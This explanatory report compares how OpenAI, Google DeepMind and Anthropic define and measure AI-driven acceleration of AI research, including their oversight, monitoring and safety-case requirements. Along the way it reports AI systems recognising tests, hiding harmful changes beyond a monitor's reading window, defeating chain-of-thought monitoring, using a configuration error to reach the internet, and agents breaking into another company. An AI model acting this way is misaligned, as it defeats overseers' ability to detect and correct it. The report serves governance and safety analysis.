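OpenAI could also claim value alignment, meaning that the model applies human values in unfamiliar situations without instructions and shows very few signs of deception or scheming. To support this claim, it might train the model to hold values that carry over to new situations, or use interpretability to suppress deceptive behaviour. Red-teamers would try to get the model to misbehave, and staff would look for problems in records of past use. But a model that recognises a test might behave well only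 during the test. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Instruction alignment is the narrower claim that the model reliably understands and follows instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out anything that could cause severe harm. OpenAI would need good rules, such as those in its Model Spec (its public document on how models should behave), and large-scale evidence that the model obeys them. Trying to escape a container or lying to appease a user would count against the claim. For AI research, the rules would also have to rule out unforeseen ways of corrupting a successor model.

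A fourth option is to accept that the model might misbehave and argue that oversight would catch it in time. Another AI could monitor the model, people could approve its actions, and OpenAI could keep logs that nobody can edit. In the suggested tests, red-teamers train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or play the agent themselves, and the monitors have to catch it reliably. If an alarm alerts a person instead of blocking the action, OpenAI would want studies showing that people with the right expertise understand such alarms and act on them before significant harm occurs.

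This is the closest the framework comes to testing whether a human check works. However, OpenAI would allow a version in which people approve only the actions that the monitoring AI refers to them, so they would have no chance to correct the monitor when it missed something.

Finally, OpenAI could argue that the model can't do harm because the system's architecture limits its access to the internet, passwords, files and memory. One way to test this is a "canary evaluation", which gives the model simpler controls that are easier to break. If it can't get past those, it probably can't get past the real ones. The architecture argument is good for a model that answers questions in a sealed environment, but less convincing for one that writes training code, since that model could harm its successor through the code itself.

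### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, oversees the framework. Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The group uses the report to decide whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts or outside testers. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk is left. It can then recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

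OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. That person also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group therefore gives expert advice but has little independent power. The framework also directs it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can check the chief executive's power. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course. But OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval to deploy a model, so the committee can respond to a bad decision only if it notices it.

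These rules leave the decisions to people, but they don't specify who or what may write the reports. The group may ask an independent expert to look at the evidence but doesn't have to. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, self-improvement comes under "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This category has three tiers:

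- At Tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps, but isn't close to a human expert. It deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting.
- At Tier 2, it has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade detection.
- At Tier 3, it is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

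The tiers combine competence with stealth, so a model that could transform AI research but was bad at hiding what it was doing would be hard to place. None of the tiers measures how much a model speeds up AI research.

The new framework sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI may deploy a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it must document why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that. But the framework mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. It also leaves out the requirement to halt at Critical.

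The August measures came after the first warning about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They deal mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

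This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a pause, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The strictest security rules cover work involving Astra and all work related to cybersecurity. The measures therefore depend on a model's general ability or its connection to cybersecurity, not on the self-improvement levels. A model doing AI research would still be monitored if it were capable enough.

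In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that a safety case for AI could yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power. It was working on a framework to codify these practices.

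Under OpenAI's initial guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use both AI agents and manual review to clean up training data, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and track whether models realise they are being tested. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

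OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) divides a model's whole life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. Before and during internal use, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. For external release, it adds further protections against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group may review some decisions, and the board committee has oversight.

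The move to internal use matters most for AI research. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, staff can then give the model access to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and to much more of the internet. The sandbox no longer provides most of the protection, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring.

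OpenAI also has a "Control Room" that can stop further output from models in research within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, which neither of the self-improvement levels would have required.

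The staged reviews are also general, which is an advantage because OpenAI reviews a model before staff start using it to build other models, whether or not it has reached High. If OpenAI carries the reviews out well, they could make up for much of what High leaves out. But they can't be more independent than the evidence they rely on.

OpenAI has started to bring in outside evidence. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and it describes their work as "complementing our safety cases". Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted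 it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

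The revised framework might have quite different thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that all developers share a series of capability thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. Perplexity is easier to measure than the effect of AI on research, but OpenAI would still need to work out what score corresponds to a model that can automate its researchers' jobs.

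## What does Google DeepMind require once AI can do machine learning research?

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research. One covers AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, and the other covers AI that could do the work of Google's own research teams. Once a model reaches either, the company must have a safety case before it releases the model or uses it for risky work in-house, such as automating research. The company also recommends strong security, but it can use weaker security instead. An earlier threshold, with lighter requirements, covers models that might be able to evade human oversight.

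These rules come from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. It is the latest version the company lists, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used this system of levels in October.

### Acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Each one describes the minimum capability at which a model would pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the first research CCL, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", when people have used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates."

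This definition contains no numbers. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) compared progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling of those rates as an example. Version 3.0 removed both the baseline and the example. In Anthropic's example, AI tools that doubled researchers' productivity made progress one and a half times as fast. That speedup would probably have fallen short of version 2.0's threshold. Whether it meets version 3.0's depends on what Google DeepMind considers substantial, and on whether "historical" includes recent years in which AI was already helping.

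Version 3.0 also made the threshold come later. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has" accelerated AI development, and the newer wording covers only a model that has. So a new model can't reach this level, however good it is at research, until its use has sped up progress, and by then it may have helped build its successor.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL to get an earlier warning. When a model reaches one, the company works out how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If it decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

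The second research CCL, "ML R&D automation level 1", applies to a model that could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. Deciding whether a model meets this threshold also takes judgment, though one can estimate the costs. If a team costs $10 million a year, including its computers, models that do the same work for $40 million wouldn't count, although they would be within the cost limit of Anthropic's replacement test.

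"Any team" most naturally means every team, which is a demanding standard. But it could also mean at least one team, and a model might meet that standard much sooner.

The level refers only to teams that make AI more capable, so a model could reach it without being any good at alignment research. Google DeepMind could then automate the work that creates the risk but still depend on people for much of its safety work.

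Google DeepMind can judge whether a model has reached a research CCL by how much AI has sped up the company's own work, as well as by test results. For weapons and hacking, it worries that outsiders will try harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, so its tests have to be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. This seems reasonable, and a real change in the pace of research is better evidence than a benchmark score, but outsiders can't see most of this evidence.

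### Security that depends on competitors

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for the acceleration CCL and level 4 for the automation CCL. The levels refer to the goals of the RAND scale, and the company chooses how to meet them. At level 3, its measures may include controls that prevent anyone from getting access alone. At level 4, they may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

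These are the highest security levels in the framework. The CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation call for "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for automation because anyone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could quickly build far more powerful systems, and the world might have no effective defence against those systems. It recommends a lower level for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights of any one model less useful to a thief. It thinks this counts against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. The argument is partly convincing, but a thief could ask a capable enough model to help rebuild the workflows.

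The company doesn't strictly have to reach either level. It can keep developing and deploying a model if it judges the model's security adequate for another reason, such as that it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. It also emphasises that the whole field must adopt level 4 together. So if every other leading developer protected such models at level 2, Google DeepMind could do the same and still follow its framework.

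### When Google DeepMind needs a safety case

When a model reaches a research CCL, Google DeepMind first develops safeguards. It might limit what the model can access, monitor it and refer suspicious behaviour to staff, audit it, train it to be better aligned, and take measures against large-scale misuse. The company then tests these safeguards, for example by having red-teamers attack them, and assesses the remaining risk. It has to add a safety case to this assessment, and deployment can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. If something goes wrong later, the company may update the safety case, and any material update goes back for review.

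The assessment may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model, and how often similar models have misbehaved. For misuse, the framework also suggests considering whether other companies' public models are just as dangerous and less well protected. The list for AI research omits this factor, which makes sense because a model that sabotages Google's code does no less damage if a competitor has a similar model.

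Version 2.0 required the company to review a safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. The company could therefore keep using a model internally after it reached a research CCL without ever reviewing a safety case.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) extended the reviews to all external deployments and, for the research CCLs, to "large scale internal deployments". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that models at these levels might act in ways nobody had directed, and that developers would probably use them in building and deploying AI.

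Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses that could enable severe threats. The framework's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. This is a better test than scale because ten engineers who let a model rewrite training code could do far more damage than 50,000 employees who use it to draft emails.

However, the company might not know in time that it needs a safety case. It promises to run its full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but it makes no such promise about internal use. It runs its wider risk process "as appropriate" throughout development. Staff could therefore start using a new model to automate research before anyone has checked whether it has reached a CCL. An alert from the previous model or evidence that research is speeding up might prevent this.

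The deployment safeguards and the safety case also don't apply to further development. Google DeepMind can keep training a model that has reached a research CCL as long as it considers its security adequate. Version 2.0 said a response plan might put "further development on hold" until the company had adequate safeguards, but later versions don't mention this option.

### Stealth, and the merger with misalignment

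Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, which cover "significant" harm that falls short of "severe". One is for stealth, a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, its ability to discover and use relevant details of its surroundings. For example, a model might work out that its monitor reads only the first few thousand words of its output, then hide a harmful change further down.

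A model reaches this level if it is good enough at both that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Being unable to rule out that risk is therefore enough for the stealth level, whereas a model reaches the acceleration CCL only once progress has actually sped up.

Google DeepMind then has to assess the misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards. It doesn't need a safety case. It can also accept the risk because it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The framework doesn't specify how much evidence this alignment judgment requires.

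The stealth level is defined almost identically to an older level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which was in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Instrumental reasoning means working out how to reach a goal, which could include whom to deceive. Version 3.0 called its whole section on misalignment "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 combined misalignment and AI research into one category and set separate conditions for the stealth level.

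Google DeepMind hasn't given an explicit reason for the merger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a member of the AI governance group GovAI, suggests that the two risks presumably arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards. The structure of the new category supports this. Google DeepMind describes the stealth level as the point where misalignment risks may begin, and the research CCLs as the points where risks from misalignment, misuse and wider effects on society may become severe. A model that can evade oversight is more dangerous if it also helps build its successors.

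However, the merger removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, and Version 3.1 has no equivalent. In the older versions, this level covered models that might undermine human control even while someone monitored their outputs, including their written reasoning. The company had no safeguard for it and described it as a subject for future work. Under Version 3.1, a model that could defeat this kind of monitoring, but hadn't sped up research and couldn't automate it, would reach only the stealth level and wouldn't need a safety case.

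This combination is fairly plausible. The blogger Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind proposed having an automated monitor read this reasoning once a model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. For example, if the model wrote that it would disable a log so that nobody noticed a change, the monitor could raise an alarm before the model acted. The company described this monitoring as "an effective mitigation".

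By version 3.0 it was "one possible mitigation", which the company "may" apply to high-stakes internal uses. In version 3.1 it is an example of a safeguard the company could add at the stealth level. The company must now add some safeguard if it considers the risk of internal use unacceptable, but not necessarily this one.

In practice, Google DeepMind relies heavily on monitoring. Zvi reports that the company monitors both its models' reasoning and their actions, and sends alarms to a dedicated response team. It considers monitoring reasoning one of its most effective techniques. To keep the reasoning informative, it avoids training models directly against the monitors or using the monitors' outputs as a training signal.

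The company expects to need AI for this kind of work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the paper the framework cites for its safeguards, proposes that oversight of sufficiently powerful systems should not rely purely on people.

### How the framework has changed

Version 1.0 of the framework, from May 2024, had categories for autonomy and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0 treated AI research as a form of misuse and dropped autonomy because a new section on "deceptive alignment" covered most of the advanced risk. Version 3.0 gave research its own category and added internal deployment. Version 3.1 merged the research category with misalignment.

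| Version | Category for AI research | When a research CCL calls for a safety case review | Levels for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Misuse | Before general public release | Instrumental Reasoning 1 and 2 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Its own | Before external or large-scale internal deployment | The same two, as illustrations |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Combined with misalignment | Before external or high-risk internal deployment | Stealth and Situational Awareness |

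Some of the smaller changes made the framework stricter. Version 2.0 warned that Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and version 3.0 removed this warning. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting risk with the words "for example", and version 3.1 deleted those words.

Other changes, such as removing the example of a doubling in the rate of progress, gave the company more freedom. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to pick out the most critical threats, but they didn't explain that deletion, which made the definition less precise. Version 3.1 lists its own changes but not the reasons for them, and gives only dates for earlier versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared companies' policies before version 3.1 came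 out, warned that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakened commitments.

### Who decides, and what outsiders make of it

Almost every requirement in the framework ends with a judgment that the risk is acceptable, so it matters who makes that judgment. Google DeepMind doesn't name any person or committee in version 3.1's one-paragraph governance section. It describes its internal governance as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, as well as procedures for escalating concerns.

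The GovAI analysis criticises this section as thin because Google DeepMind doesn't say who makes each decision, who can stop a deployment, how staff escalate concerns, or how the company settles disputes between teams. This omission is serious because readers can't tell whether the people who approve a safety case are independent of the people who want to deploy the model.

The analysis also describes the stealth level as arguably the most important TCL to get right, but calls its definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. It adds that Google DeepMind doesn't explain when it would involve outside experts, what role they would play or what information they would receive. It recommends something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

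The analysis still considers version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall. It praises the stronger security against insiders and the use of TCLs to deal with risks before they become severe. It also tentatively welcomes the company's decision not to publish a separate framework for legal compliance, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which have each published one.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have replied publicly. It released version 3.1 without a press release and added a short note about the TCLs to its announcement from the previous September.

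## Has any company reached its threshold?

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that it had met its threshold, after reporting in August that its models still fell short. OpenAI rates its newest models High for self-improvement, the lower of its two levels, but not Critical. Google DeepMind has found no significant acceleration of its research, which would leave it below both of its levels.

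Each company decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold. METR has checked only Anthropic's conclusion in depth, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

### Anthropic's "no", from February to August

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

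METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. Much of its criticism was about the survey, which had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

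METR accepted the conclusion anyway because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field since its release. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence for a model that has been public for months, but it wouldn't help in assessing a new model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

METR also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before that point. This objection turned out to be more important, as METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress began speeding up in October 2025, four months before the February report, although it thinks AI was only one of the causes at first.

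In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, which made research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't believe research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so the company judged that it hadn't met the threshold.

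Anthropic also tested whether its models can substitute for its researchers, using a benchmark called CoBench. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and the other scores were 54.8 and 50.3 percent, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 missed more than a third of the available marks, while the replacement test in Anthropic's policy requires models to be able to do all the work of its research staff. Any pass mark on a benchmark like this is partly a guess, because a model could score 90 percent and still be very bad at an essential task that the benchmark leaves out.

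*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Thezvi's commentary on the document, observes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than in February, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one. Thezvi complains that Anthropic several times conceded the substance of his objections without changing its conclusions.

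METR reviewed this report too, and could compare it with a private version. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could agree that this is plausible and still answer "no", because its policy now treats the threshold as crossed only once the company determines that it has been.

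### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and lists this assessment separately from its reviews of the Risk Reports.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, its internal surveys, and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. It believes the two employees it worked with most closely know more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at Anthropic. The company refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

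METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's plainer summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

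METR's overall judgment was less precise than the index. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The range is presumably wider because METR allowed for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, which a confidence interval can't account for.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it stresses that this is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI's share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

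Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them with their research and doesn't yet do much of it alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. It found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

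METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. KSL quotes him as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster." The second reason is a good one, since publishing what speeds up AI research would presumably help other developers do it faster. But it doesn't explain why government officials shouldn't see the full text, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

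METR is reasonably independent. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for an industry slowdown before METR finished its work.

### How the answer became "yes"

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and commented that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have "already been crossed". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings but did not say the threshold had been crossed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report "in the coming weeks" that would include where Anthropic stood against its policy.

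Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks in an S-1 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the first public version, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that AI-assisted research could make models more capable faster than it could develop safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. It also presented that research as essential to its business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing to mean that the core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

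According to press coverage, Anthropic changed its position on whether it had reached the threshold in the amended versions. On 2 November it described the threshold as possibly imminent, and on 10 November it treated the threshold as met. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic bases this on what it expects from future models.

Because forecasts count under the policy, the company could declare the threshold crossed when METR's best estimate was slightly below a doubling. If progress is already 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share is growing and nobody can find a bottleneck, a doubling is fairly natural to expect. Some outsiders expect much more. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

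The company may also have had a legal motive, though this probably explains the timing better than the conclusion. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out of its filing, but they rarely sue over one that it overstated, so lawyers tend to prefer the more alarming version. METR and Cotra had no such incentive and reached nearly the same conclusion.

Crossing the threshold has had modest practical consequences so far. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and outside review is now compulsory if the company redacts it heavily. Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run 20 days after the 10 November filing, but crossing the threshold did not require either step under the policy.

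### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its latest determination in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. It has never rated a model Critical in that category.

OpenAI expects to get closer to its threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is "making strong progress" towards a model that can do AI research, including alignment research, by March 2028. Whether that model would be Critical depends on how OpenAI interprets its loosely worded leading indicator.

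Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. "End-to-end" refers to the whole research process, which can speed up much less than a single step does. If AI halves the time it takes to write an experiment's code, but the experiment then waits three weeks for computers, the research as a whole is barely faster.

Two leading companies with comparable models reported surprisingly different results within weeks of each other. Google DeepMind's staff may rely less on AI, or a larger company may have more slow steps that don't involve AI. The two companies might also be measuring different things. METR assessed only Anthropic, so there is no comparable outside estimate for Google DeepMind that could settle the matter.

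### What a 1.9-fold speed-up means under each definition

Suppose METR's central estimate is exactly right. Whether that counts as crossing a threshold depends on whose threshold it is.

Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. METR compared the company's pace with its earlier pace, so its figure needs converting. If the earlier pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, a gain of 0.9. If AI supplied 80 percent of that gain, or 0.72, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. The new pace is about 1.6 times that, which is below the threshold.

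The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and just over 2 at the top. On METR's figures, Anthropic had probably not yet doubled its rate of progress in the sense its policy requires, though it might have. The true multiple is higher than this calculation gives if Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, or if progress would have slowed by now without AI.

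Since July, progress must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over three generations of models without significant help from AI. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, and the fastest sustained pace was probably at least as high. Progress at 1.9 times the average would then be at most 1.9 times the fastest pace, which again falls short.

If a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up, as in Anthropic's example, a year at 1.9 times the usual rate would bring a 65-fold scale-up, compared with the 81-fold that would count as a doubling. METR's interval runs from 27-fold to about 470-fold. These figures assume that each point on the index represents the same amount of effective scale-up, which may not be true.

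OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is much further off. OpenAI's example is a generation's worth of improvement in four weeks, kept up for several months. If that much improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, it would take about ten and a half weeks at 1.9 times the speed and about seven at 2.8 times. But a company in Anthropic's position would almost certainly have reached OpenAI's High threshold, since it is hard to see how AI could nearly double the pace of progress while being less useful than a competent assistant.

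Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because people have used the model. Nearly doubling the pace of progress in a year, mostly thanks to AI, seems to fit. A company that did this would have been a borderline case under the version in force until September 2025, which gave a doubling as its example.

| Threshold | What it takes | Where a 1.9-fold speed-up falls |
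|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Arguably over |
| OpenAI, High | Impact of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Almost certainly over |
| Anthropic, acceleration test | Twice the rate, observed or expected | Probably just short if observed, over if Anthropic expects a little more |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Far short |
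| Anthropic, replacement test | All research staff's work at up to five times the cost | Speed alone can't show this |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Any research team's work at similar cost | Speed alone can't show this |

The two thresholds in the last rows are about what AI can do without people. METR found that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers, which suggests that the company hasn't reached that point, even though its research is much faster. Readers can therefore learn very little about Google DeepMind or OpenAI from a headline such as "Anthropic crosses AI research threshold", because either company could be in the same position and truthfully report something else.

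### Why the speed-up is so hard to measure

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

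People may also be answering different questions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and distinguished this from how long the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days. If the dashboard is only mildly useful and they would never have spent two days on it, the gain in value is small even though the gain in speed is large.

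Even an accurate productivity figure would have to be converted into a rate of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff who worked four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood considered a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time, and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55. If Anthropic's researchers were 12 times as productive, most of the extra productivity either went into something other than faster progress or was lost while they waited for computers.

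Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding and other work matter equally and the other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

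But Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and concise as a line written before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the true increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles in the same simple case. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

A controlled experiment should be better than either method. In early 2025, METR ran one and found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). When METR tried again with newer tools, it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long people spent on a task when they had several agents working at once. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

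Benchmarks avoid these problems but have others. The AECI covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and models might improve faster at these than at the messy work that makes up much of research. Saturated tests can't measure further improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a year of ordinary progress look like an acceleration.

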